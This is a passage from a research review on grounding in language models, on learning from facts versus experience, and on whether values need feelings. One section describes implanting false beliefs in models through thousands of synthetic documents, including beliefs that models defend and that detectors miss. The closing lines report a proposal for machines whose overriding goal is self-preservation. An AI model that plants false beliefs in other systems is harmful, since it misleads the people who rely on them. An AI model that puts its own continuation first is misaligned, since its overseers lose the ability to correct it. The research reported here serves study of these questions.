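| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The strongest models now rate sensory content at least as well as emotion and thought. Size seems to matter a good deal. In Google's Gemma family, the correlation for the senses rose from −0.09 in the smallest model to 0.70 in the largest. The two Qwen models may differ in more than their use of images, so the table doesn't show that using images makes ratings worse. But a small model that has never processed a picture can evidently estimate quite well how much people see, hear and taste things.

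Movement is still a weakness, though this result rests on a single scale. Larger models often did worse on it than smaller ones, which may mean that they interpret the question differently from people. (Models that researchers have fine-tuned on sensorimotor ratings, like those in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), are a separate case, because they have already seen some of the answers.)

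### Listing what comes to mind

A rating question tells the model which aspect of a word to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues also tested what models produce when the prompt doesn't specify an aspect. They repeated a German study using English translations of 293 of its abstract nouns. In the original study, people listed properties or situations that came to mind for each noun. The instructions give "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". People can feel a hug, friends are social, joy is an internal state, and the sun is only a verbal association.

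For each noun, the researchers calculated what share of the properties fell into each of these four categories, for people and for each model. For each category, they correlated the human and model shares across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations. A model can produce the right overall amount of each kind of property and still do badly on this measure. Suppose people give mostly bodily properties for "adventure" and none for "theory", and a model does the reverse. The totals could be identical, but the correlation across those two words would be −1.

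| | Internal states | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The highest correlation among the 21 models was about 0.38, for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. In another experiment, where the task was to give five clues to a word, the best model reached 0.37 on abstract words, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. Models did better on concrete words, which is why Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract concepts, but the scores on concrete words were only 0.36 to 0.53, also far below the human figure of 0.92.

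The 0.97 figure probably exaggerates the gap. It comes from comparing German words with German words, whereas the models worked from translations and another language model sorted their answers into categories. This sorting is difficult even for people, and two of the researchers who did it by hand agreed on only 69% of the properties. A group of English speakers would probably not reach 0.97 under these conditions either. Still, most of the gap is likely to be real, because using human sorters changed the models' average correlation by only about 0.01, and the experiment with clues used English words from the start.

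Its cause is less clear. Asking for twelve properties instead of four raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.35, but all three models in the table still mentioned internal states at most about half as often as people. Telling the models to recall moments when they had personally encountered the thing made all three worse. Telling them to write whatever an ordinary person would think of first helped Claude Opus 4.6 (0.34) but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4.

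Fine-tuning models to be helpful assistants also seems to contribute. With the same instructions, Qwen3 8B reached 0.45 without this training and 0.36 with it. The untuned version also mentioned internal states more often. Both Qwen models with vision did slightly worse than their text-only counterparts.

Lacking a body is probably not the main cause of the gap between models and people, because the models mentioned sensations and actions about as often as people did. They mentioned fewer emotions and other internal states, which people write about constantly. It seems more likely that the models have much of the relevant information but use it differently. On the 93 words that appear in both the rating and listing tasks, with the same three categories, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating but only 32% when listing. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar split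 between knowledge and use in models that could correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then failed to apply it.

### Looking for the information inside a model

If a model has information it doesn't use, researchers should be able to find it inside the model. At each point in a text, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, few of which mean much individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few patterns, called features, chosen from many thousands. One feature might be active mainly in text about food.

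Chlapanis and colleagues searched for such features in two of the smaller Gemma models. They took 425 nouns that are abstract or that people associate strongly with sensations and actions, emotion, or social life. Another model wrote ten riddle-like sentences ending in each noun. A sentence for "surprise" describes people who seem to have forgotten a birthday and then jump out of the dark. The researchers removed the last word and recorded which features were active just before the Gemma model would have to supply it. They kept features that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind, and compared these features' activity with people's ratings of the 751 nouns.

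For most scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, sometimes higher than the correlation for the ratings the model gave when asked. Some features matched people's ratings well even for the senses, which these small models rated badly. Choosing the best of many features inflates the correlations a little, but with 751 words, luck alone could hardly produce a correlation of 0.6.

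The researchers tested whether the features influence what a model writes by steering the smaller model, which means holding one feature at a high value while the model listed properties. Steering with a sensory feature increased sensorimotor properties by 5.3%, steering with an internal-state feature increased internal-state properties by 9.4%, and steering with a social feature increased social properties by 14.7%.

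The features therefore have some effect on what the model writes, but steering did not make it list properties the way people do. Increasing emotion for every word doesn't help a model identify the words that people associate with emotion. The features also don't show that the model has sensations. One of the best sensory features responds to edible things, and a model can learn which words are about food without tasting any.

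### Concepts from predicting words

Other evidence is more favourable to text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied models trained only to predict text, without images or fine-tuning. They gave their main model, Meta's LLaMA3-70B, example descriptions, each followed by the right word, and then asked it for the word that matched a new description, such as a round, glowing object in the night sky. It was right 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

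To check whether the model was only copying, the researchers paired a description with a false label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked the model about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the false label. As they added correct examples for other words, it increasingly gave the right word. This rules out simple copying, but the model could still be relying on a good memory for definitions.

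The researchers then used the model's internal state after each description as its representation of the concept. These representations agreed well with people's judgements. Their similarities correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word embeddings. The representations also gave the right category for 90.6% of objects. On 48 of 52 scales for particular kinds of things, such as the speed of animals, the correlation with people's judgements was above 0.5, and the median across all 52 was 0.82. To do well on such scales, a model has to represent cheetahs as very fast but only medium-sized.

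The representations did less well at predicting people's judgements of pictures. People saw three objects and chose the odd one out. The representations predicted 52.4% of these choices. Guessing would get 33%, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. Errors were most common when people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture. A comparison with representations built from human judgements also found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. Colour is also where people born blind differ most from sighted people.

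The model's representations also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, including activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But representations built from human judgements explained more of the activity in the early visual areas. A model trained on text seems to capture what kind of thing a person is looking at better than it captures the visual details.

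These results are compatible with *The Grounding Gap*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues mostly studied physical objects, and they measured how concepts relate to one another inside the model rather than the text it produces unprompted. They note that models do not necessarily use these representations when writing ordinary text. Some of the structure found in humans may also be missing from models altogether. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) reports that some regularities in how imagination is organised recur across groups of people, but language models of all sizes fail to reproduce them.

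### Can a model inherit grounding?

Philosophers and scientists who accept all these findings can still disagree about whether the word "lemon" means anything to a model. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a conversation with a chatbot, Harnad writes that understanding "can only come from bottom-up sensorimotor grounding". He means that a system must be able to interact with the things its words refer to as well as a person can, for as long as anyone cares to test it. He sees a language model, like a dictionary, as a tool for people whose words are already grounded. He is also unimpressed by proposals to combine models with robots. In his view, a toddler-like robot that had learned about cats for itself could use a language model to learn more words, but the model would not ground those words.

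*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two co-authors, argues that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. A person can look at snow and write that it is white. The model receives only the sentence, so it learns how people describe the world. It can still give excellent answers because the people who wrote its training text had already connected the words to things. In the paper's view, the model relies on those connections without having any of its own.

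The paper also defines when a borrowed answer is sound. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Under the formula, every claim in the answer must be one that the person could have reached. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers. The conclusion that a model lacks grounding comes from the paper's diagram, not from the formula. The diagram has an arrow for experience from people to the world but none from the model.

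Floridi and his co-authors reach the same conclusion about robots and models that learn from pictures, because these process digital representations of the world. But a human brain also works from nerve impulses rather than from the world itself. Their answer is that human perception is continuous, richer, and part of a social life in which people hold one another responsible for what they say. These differences are real, but a robot could have each feature to some degree, so they seem a poor basis for a sharp line between having grounding and merely borrowing it.

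People also rely on other speakers for the meaning of some words. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other speakers could tell the difference. Perhaps a language community can give a model's words meaning in the same way. An obvious objection is that Putnam had seen plenty of trees and a friend could have shown him an elm, whereas a text-only model would have to rely on other speakers for the meaning of every word.

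The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière go further and argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has no body. On their view, training can give a state the function of tracking something. For example, rewarding a model for true statements about Paris favours internal states that track the city itself and not just how people use its name. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text may be enough for this in some limited areas. *A Categorical Analysis* replies that this tracking depends on the grounding already present in what people wrote. That is true, but people also depend on other speakers when they refer to Aristotle.

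*Machines of Meaning* (Nunes and Antunes, 2024) also considers where a system's rules come from. It discusses John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which Searle answers questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook, without understanding a word of Chinese. If the rules completely simulated a Chinese speaker, the symbols could be grounded in that speaker's experience, and Searle would be only one part of a larger system that understands. A language model is a less clear case, because its rules come from the writing of millions of people and do not completely simulate any one of them. Nunes and Antunes think inherited rules are not enough, and that a machine must also use symbols with others and experience the situations in which those symbols matter to its goals.

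Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, ask about intelligence instead of meaning. They define it as having goals, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict without it. The other three abilities do need grounding, but an environment that responds consistently to a program's actions can provide it, even an entirely digital one. Their example is a program that has to earn money on the internet. It could sell software fixes, data processing and small programs it writes, see which pays best, and do more of that.

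This argument concerns a machine's own interaction, and Ma and Narayanan leave open whether text alone can ground meaning. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but say that intelligence, as they define it, doesn't require such intuition. A program could make a fortune selling software without expecting a dropped cup to fall, but it would not have the human concept of a cup.

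### What would tell these views apart?

The experiments so far mostly cannot settle whether text alone can ground a model's concepts. Harnad doesn't predict that text-only models will fail a test made of words, and he attributes their abilities to patterns in language that emerge at a very large scale. Floridi and his co-authors expect a model to do well wherever people have written enough, as does anyone who thinks that reference can be inherited. Ma and Narayanan accept that prediction can succeed without grounding. All of these views are compatible with a correlation of 0.93 for pleasantness and 0.38 for listed properties.

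The results suggest that text contains enough information about the senses for a model to match people's ratings of how strongly they see, hear or taste things. It still seems to contain too little for a model to match people on finer details of colour and texture, and the evidence about movement is mixed.

A more revealing test would be to connect a text-trained model to a camera or a robot arm for the first time. Patel and Pavlick's grid was a very small version of this test. If the structure a model learns from text is nearly right, a few examples should be enough to link hundreds of words to what the camera shows. If Harnad is right that grounding has to be built from the bottom up, the model should have to relearn most of its categories from the things themselves.

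Testing existing models with vision would be a poor substitute for this test, because many have learned from huge numbers of captioned pictures. Researchers would also have to check that the model was using the camera. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the language part of such models often outweighs the part that processes images, so they sometimes answer without relying on the picture. Quick success would be awkward for Harnad but not for Floridi and his co-authors, who already count pictures as borrowed content.

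## Does training on experience teach a model more than training on facts?

Engineers can teach an existing language model about an unfamiliar fruit in several ways. They can train it further on statements about the fruit, or on people's accounts of eating it. They can also leave the model unchanged and show it those accounts whenever someone asks a question, or connect it to a robot arm and let it handle the fruit. These methods differ in what they change inside the system as well as in what they teach, which makes it hard to compare facts with experience.

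### What changes in the system

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to raise the probability the model gives to each next word in the training text. If that probability is p, the usual measure of error is −ln p, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the error from 2.3 to 0.7. The procedure is the same for an encyclopaedia, a list of human ratings or a diary. Fine-tuning on a diary therefore makes small changes to weights that the model also uses for everything else, rather than storing each episode as a separate memory.

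A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. Memories in the prompt don't change the model's weights, and they have no effect once they are removed. If there are too many to fit, a program can store them and add the relevant ones to each prompt.

According to *Agentic Robotics* (2026), a robot can store what it learns from its own interactions as written guidance, reusable programs or new weights, and some robots combine these.

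### Reciting a fact and using it

Fine-tuning on bare statements can produce narrow knowledge. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a small model that learned 300 facts about capitals from plain statements. It completed 99.5% of them when the request matched the form of the training text, but none when the request was formatted as a list. Four times as much training made no difference. When the training included five forms, the model got 97.7% of the list requests right.

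O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version learned each fact from a single sentence in two formats. Another learned it from 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Models trained on the repeated sentence often gave the relevant fact without answering the question. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under marking that accepted the fact alone. For models trained on varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points.

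The models also forgot earlier facts as they learned new ones. After learning twenty facts in a row from repeated statements, a model answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly, compared with 46% for a model that had varied examples. Forgetting depended mainly on how the researchers taught the later facts. When they taught one fact and then ten others, the model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first correctly if the later ten came with varied examples, and 8% or 9% if they came as repeated statements, however it had learned the first. Even when a model failed every question about a fact, it usually still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before training.

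The original model did much better when it had the fact in its prompt, getting 91% of answers right under the more generous marking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier work with the same pattern, including the finding that training a model on "A is B" doesn't teach it that B is A. So if a model trained on stories does better than one trained on a list of facts, the reason may be that the list was repetitive, or that the facts were in the weights instead of the prompt.

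### How deeply can a fact go?

Researchers have found that they can implant facts more effectively by training a model on thousands of documents that take those facts for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) with 24 false facts, including that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where it was true. The researchers mixed these with ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a large model on the mixture.

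The researchers counted a belief as deep if the model used it in related tasks, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents truths. The model trained on the cake documents recommended 450°F in recipes and took that temperature into account when estimating a bakery's budget for oven maintenance. For most facts, models kept the false belief when the researchers warned them that their training had included something false. They also kept it through four rounds of argument with another model, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

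Putting the false fact in the prompt also changed how models reasoned, but they often abandoned the belief when challenged. Editing particular connections inside the model worked badly throughout. Training on documents failed most often when the false fact contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. A detector trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish most implanted falsehoods from truths, but it missed the most plausible ones.

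Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get the same depth without training a new model for each fact. They fine-tuned one model on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document starting with its fact in a tag, and then put new facts in the tag. With 10,000 training facts, the model acted on a new fact 86% of the time when answering simple questions, without mentioning where the fact came from, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. Under pressure, it abandoned the fact more easily than models trained on documents about that one fact.

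These experiments make it hard to argue that facts learned from text are always superficial. A model can give a wrong cake recipe, defend it and draw the right conclusions about the oven without any record of anyone baking. But the documents also describe many uses and consequences of the facts, so "facts" here means much more than the entries in a knowledge base.

### From descriptions to behaviour

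A model may learn facts about how to behave without acting on them. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on statements that a chatbot called Axolotl prefers words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o didn't immediately behave that way, but it learned to do so faster when they then trained it on the behavior. After four rounds, half its words began with vowels, while a copy that hadn't been trained on the statements took seven rounds to reach that level. In the smaller GPT-4o mini, the statements made no significant difference.

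In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) trained models on the code of short computer programs without any examples of the programs running. Suppose a program called Snurg doubles a number and adds three. A model that has only read the code should answer 13 when asked for the Snurg of 5. In one test, training on the code a single time was about as effective as training on 100 worked examples. The models also needed training on other programs that came with worked examples, so that they learned how code relates to results. Even then, they were less reliable than models that could see the code when answering.

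This fits Ryle's argument that rules are useless to someone without the ability to apply them. It also counts against the idea that every skill needs its own practice, because practice with some programs made descriptions of other programs usable. However, the tasks were calculations and artificial grammars, which can be described completely, whereas no one has written so complete a description of how to ride a bicycle.

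### Training on how things feel to people

*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (March 2026) tested whether training on human ratings of sensation and movement could improve GPT-4o mini. The study used 2,358 words from the Lancaster norms, with one training example for each word on each of the eleven scales. A typical example paired the question of how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing with the average human rating. The study also trained other versions of the model on Dutch ratings, which cover only the six senses, or on 800 multiple-choice questions about perception.

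The researchers tested the models on 1,572 other words and correlated each model's dissimilarity matrix with people's.

| | English words, all scales | Dutch words, senses only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| After English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| After Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain carried over between languages, and some carried over from the senses to movement. The Dutch ratings contained nothing about parts of the body, but they raised the correlation for movement from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste improved less than most scales, perhaps because most words have almost no taste and the ratings gave the model little to learn from.

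The gain transferred poorly between kinds of task. The version trained on multiple-choice questions was no better than the original on five of the eleven scales. The study doesn't report whether training on ratings helps a model answer questions about perception. This reverse test matters more because a model that gives "sandpaper" a high score for touch may be no better at choosing a cloth that won't scratch a lens.

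The researchers describe the change as a reorganisation of the model's representations, because the words it rated most accurately before training were not the ones it rated most accurately afterwards. However, they measured only its answers. Before training, its ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's, even though larger models rate the senses well without special training. The model may already have had much of the information and mainly learned how people use a scale from 0 to 5. People's ratings are also a borderline kind of experience, because they summarise what people sense, but "apple scores 4 for taste" is itself a fact.

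### Giving a model someone's life story

An interview preserves much more of a person's experience than a rating does. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans about their lives and views. They put each transcript in a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer surveys as that person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers about 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. A model given only facts such as age, sex and race was about 71% as accurate.

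The interviews may have done better partly because they contained far more information than the facts alone. Park and colleagues had a model turn each transcript into a list of points, which kept what people had said but lost how they had said it. With these lists, accuracy fell only to about 83%, so the advantage in predicting survey answers came almost entirely from the content of the life stories. The two-hour interviews about people's lives and opinions also covered some of the same topics as the survey.

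The form of a prompt can also matter. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal distinction between true and false statements changed much more with conversations in which the model had apparently played a role than with stories, even a story about a conscious model with the same name. The comparison used only two stories, but it suggests that a model may treat an episode differently if the prompt presents it as something the model took part in.

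### The era of experience

All these methods use material from people. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own interactions. They write that a program that imitates people can reach human ability at many things but can't discover what no person knows, and that developers have already used most of the best human data or soon will. Data from a program's own actions doesn't run out in the same way, because the program gets into new situations as it improves.

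Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents, programs that take a series of actions towards a goal, to keep learning over months or years. They also want the rewards that guide learning to come from the consequences of the agents' actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it can reward only what experts already think is good, but a program that gets feedback from people who ate the cake could find a better recipe that no expert would have approved. Similarly, a program trained only on human thought from 300 years ago would reason about physics as Newton did, and could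 not discover his errors without experiments.

This is a strong argument that interaction can lead to new knowledge. It is weaker as a prediction about all kinds of learning, because a proof checker gives immediate and reliable feedback, which is much rarer in medicine or friendship. It also doesn't show that interaction gives machines *human* concepts, since AlphaProof's 100 million proofs don't involve everyday objects such as apples.

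### Learning from mistakes without a score

Most websites give no signal of whether a program has done the right thing. A form may seem to go through even though half the fields are wrong. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a way for a model to learn from interaction without a score. They started with expert demonstrations. At each step, the model also tried some actions of its own and recorded what happened, such as an error message after it entered an invalid date.

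The researchers used these results in two ways. First, they trained the model to predict the result of each action, as a world model does, before training it on the experts' actions. Second, they had the model compare the results of its own action and the expert's, and explain in writing why the expert's was better. Suppose a shopper wants a shirt for under $20. The expert clicks on a blue one for $15, and the model tries a red one for $30. The model would write that the red shirt is over budget, and the researchers would then train it on that explanation along with the expert's choice.

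The table gives success rates, in percent, for a model with about 8 billion weights on four of the eight kinds of task.

| | Demonstrations only | With predicting results | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Planning trips | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| Simulated household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| Using realistic websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The improvement ranged from 0.6 to 18.4 points across all eight kinds of task and three models. In unfamiliar household settings, predicting results raised the success rate from 63.3% to 78.1%. The benefits remained when the researchers trained the models further with scores.

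One comparison isolates the value of seeing consequences. Another version of the model explained the experts' actions without trying any alternatives. Training on those explanations lowered its success at shopping from 47.3% to 25.0%, whereas training on explanations based on observed results raised it to 58.2%. The ungrounded explanations could contain invented facts, and nothing in the training would correct them. But both versions also learned from demonstrations, which are records of experts' actions, so the experiment compares two kinds of experience with one rather than experience with facts.

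### Agents that keep notes

Many newer agents learn by writing notes for themselves, without any change to their weights. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes 13 agents that spent 30 hours on a virtual island, setting their own goals and recording what happened. The researchers compared them with 13 agents that had the same model but empty memory files. When asked to put objects on a tall spire, the experienced agents placed 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. Since the two groups differed only in their memory files, the files must account for the gap.

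An agent that practises also gets more chances to succeed by luck. To control for this, *EdgeBench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six fresh two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous run did better. Results in robotics are less clear. *SEAR* (2026) found that three short attempts did as well as one long session when the model succeeded early, and that a library of saved skills helped mainly models of middling ability. The library passed wrong beliefs as well as skills on to later tasks.

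*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways for an agent to remember earlier attempts at a task. Its 20 text games were designed with hidden and often perverse rules so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. In one game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch. Agents played each game five or ten times. Some kept complete records of earlier attempts (episodes), while others turned them into lessons or rules, which are closer to facts. The table gives average scores with two models.

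| What the agent kept | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Complete records | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Written lessons after each attempt (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| Lessons about reasoning (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| A revised prompt and program (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that complete records can beat summaries, and with Kimi K3 they clearly beat both kinds of written lesson. But with Claude Opus 5, lessons written after each attempt did about as well as complete records, and the revised prompt and program did better. Perhaps a stronger model writes better rules. Rules can also do harm. One agent failed to make a gem from a particular combination of ingredients and wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. An agent with the full record could have reconsidered. The people who wrote rules for Cyc had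 trouble with the same kind of overgeneralisation.

The agents still learned less flexibly than the best human players, who tried more varied strategies. The top human's score peaked at 84.3, compared with 80.1 for the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, though the agent had a higher average. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes agents that accumulated memories and sensible reflections but kept making the same mistakes, so having a record of an experience evidently doesn't guarantee learning from it.

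### What a fair comparison would need

No published experiment seems to have compared the abilities of copies of a model trained on facts with those of copies trained on first-person episodes, keeping the content and amount of text the same. The nearest experiments compare different kinds of documents. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents implanted beliefs better than plain explanatory text of the same total length. They also compared 40,000 paraphrases of one description with 40,000 more varied documents. Variety made little difference when the model was asked about the belief directly, but it helped a great deal when the model had to apply the belief elsewhere. The varied documents, such as news reports and textbooks, weren't episodes from anyone's life, so this result supports variety more than experience.

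*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on invented events, written either as structured lists of facts or as news stories, blog posts and similar documents. The lists improved the models' answers least. But the lists contained less text, so the models saw it more often, and repetition encourages memorising the wording.

A better experiment could use a few hundred facts about an invented island, such as that the bark of a certain tree burns the skin when wet. One copy of a model would learn these facts from varied statements, a second from third-person reports, and a third from first-person episodes, such as someone grabbing a branch after rain and burning their hand. The three training sets would have the same total length, and each fact would appear equally often and in the same number of wordings in each set. The tests would include direct questions,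 new problems, and tasks in a simulation of the island, with equal numbers of questions written like statements and like stories.

Another copy could explore the simulated island itself, while a partner trained on the explorer's records without choosing any actions. If the explorer learned more, the difference would come from acting, not from the information in the records. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same material in the prompt. *Latent learning* (2025) offers a way to keep such comparisons fair. It lets one version of a model look up past episodes without training it to predict them, so both versions learn from the same number of words.

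The hardest part would be giving the episodes and the statements the same content. A person who grabs the bark also drops a basket, looks for water and warns a friend. Removing these details would leave little more than a fact in the first person, but keeping them would give the episode more information than the statement. The researchers could therefore test both versions, along with a third that adds the details to the list as separate statements. If a model still learned more from the episodes than from the longer list, their form would matter. If it learned the same amount from both, the form would make no difference, but episodes would still be worth collecting, because hardly anyone asked to list facts about a tree would mention the basket.

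## Do values depend on needs and feelings?

A model trained on episodes from the imaginary island might warn every visitor about the burning bark, but it has no skin to burn. Some scientists and philosophers think this limits what a machine can value. They argue that things matter to a creature because they affect how well it fares, so a system with nothing at stake can describe values but cannot hold them. If they are right, no amount of training on such episodes would give a machine values, because a record of someone else's burn does not give it a stake in anything.

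A need can be a condition a system must maintain to keep working, or something a creature feels, such as hunger. A phone needs a charged battery but presumably doesn't feel that need. The argument that values depend on needs and feelings is usually about creatures that have both kinds of need.

### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". A program that recommends medicine for a sick child will run the same way tomorrow whether the child recovers or dies, while the child's father lies awake worrying.

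The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio traces this difference to homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the range needed for life. A creature that regulates these badly dies, so things can be good or bad for it before it has any thoughts about them. Damasio holds that feelings such as hunger and relief are how a creature with a mind experiences the state of its body, and that human values grew out of these feelings.

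But what is good for someone and what they care about can differ. A woman who leaves money in her will to protect whales cares what happens to them after her death, when it can no longer affect her. A defender of the argument could reply that the thought of dead whales distresses her now. It may, but that distress is then part of caring about whales and doesn't show that she needs them for anything.

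The argument also depends on what it means to hold a value. If holding a value means making consistent choices, a machine that reliably protects children holds one whether or not it has needs. If it means that outcomes feel good or bad, a machine without felt experience has no values by definition, however it behaves. A more testable claim is that anyone who lacks the relevant feelings will choose badly, even if they know all the facts.

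### Somatic markers

Damasio's best-known evidence for this claim is a patient he called Elliot, described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a brain tumour along with damaged tissue from Elliot's frontal lobes. His intelligence and memory were still good, but he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents, and he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. In the laboratory he could think of many ways to handle a social problem, predict their results, and reason well about moral dilemmas, but he then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. He also talked about his losses without any sign of distress.

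Damasio explained such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When an action turns out badly, the brain associates the situation with the state of the body at the time, such as a tight stomach. When the person later considers something similar, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps bring back some of that state. The unpleasant feeling marks the option as one to avoid before the person has thought it through. Pleasant feelings can likewise mark an option as attractive. This would explain how bodily needs could determine what is relevant, as Dreyfus thought. Damasio also allowed for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates the reaction without the body having to react.

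Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with a gambling task in which people draw 100 cards from four decks. Cards from two decks win $100 each, but occasional large fines mean that players lose an average of $250 for every ten cards. Cards from the other two decks win only $50 each, but the fines are smaller, so players gain an average of $250 for every ten cards. Healthy people gradually moved to the better decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing from the bad ones. In a 1997 experiment, healthy people began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, and started choosing the better decks before they could explain why. The patients did not sweat in advance, and some continued to choose badly even after working out which decks were bad.

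Later experiments weakened this evidence. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more detailed questions in 2004 and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, so their choices could be explained without unconscious bodily signals. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noticed that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, which players later have to discount. When they rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. These patients may therefore have trouble changing a first impression, which is a problem with learning and not necessarily with feeling.

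Another study found that people with spinal injuries, whose brains receive much less information from the body, performed normally on the task. Damasio can answer that some signals bypass the spinal cord, or that the as-if loop is enough. But if a simulated reaction works as well as a real one, the theory gives little reason to think that a machine with some equivalent of the simulation would need a body.

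### Damage in infancy

Elliot had grown up with a healthy brain and could still say what was right. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in early childhood. One was run over at 15 months, and the other had a tumour removed at three months. Both had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-educated parents, but they stole, lied and showed little remorse, and punishment made no difference. Unlike Elliot, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. They thought about dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment, as children of about ten do.

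This suggests that people need certain emotional responses to acquire moral knowledge, even if they can keep it after losing them. Two patients are a very small sample, but a larger study had similar results. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people with ventromedial damage from childhood were unusually likely to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. People whose damage came in adulthood rejected such actions as often as anyone else.

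The early damage may have prevented these patients from learning from reward and punishment in general, so it is hard to isolate the role of feelings. The cases also concern how children learn, so they don't show whether a machine that learns differently could acquire the same knowledge without feelings.

### Machines that can come to harm

Researchers usually define an intelligent machine as one that achieves goals. Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask "whose goals?" They propose machines whose overriding goal is to keep themselves intact, as living things do. Such a machine would judge what it should do by monitoring its own condition. This might give it an equivalent of feeling and a reason to care about its actions.

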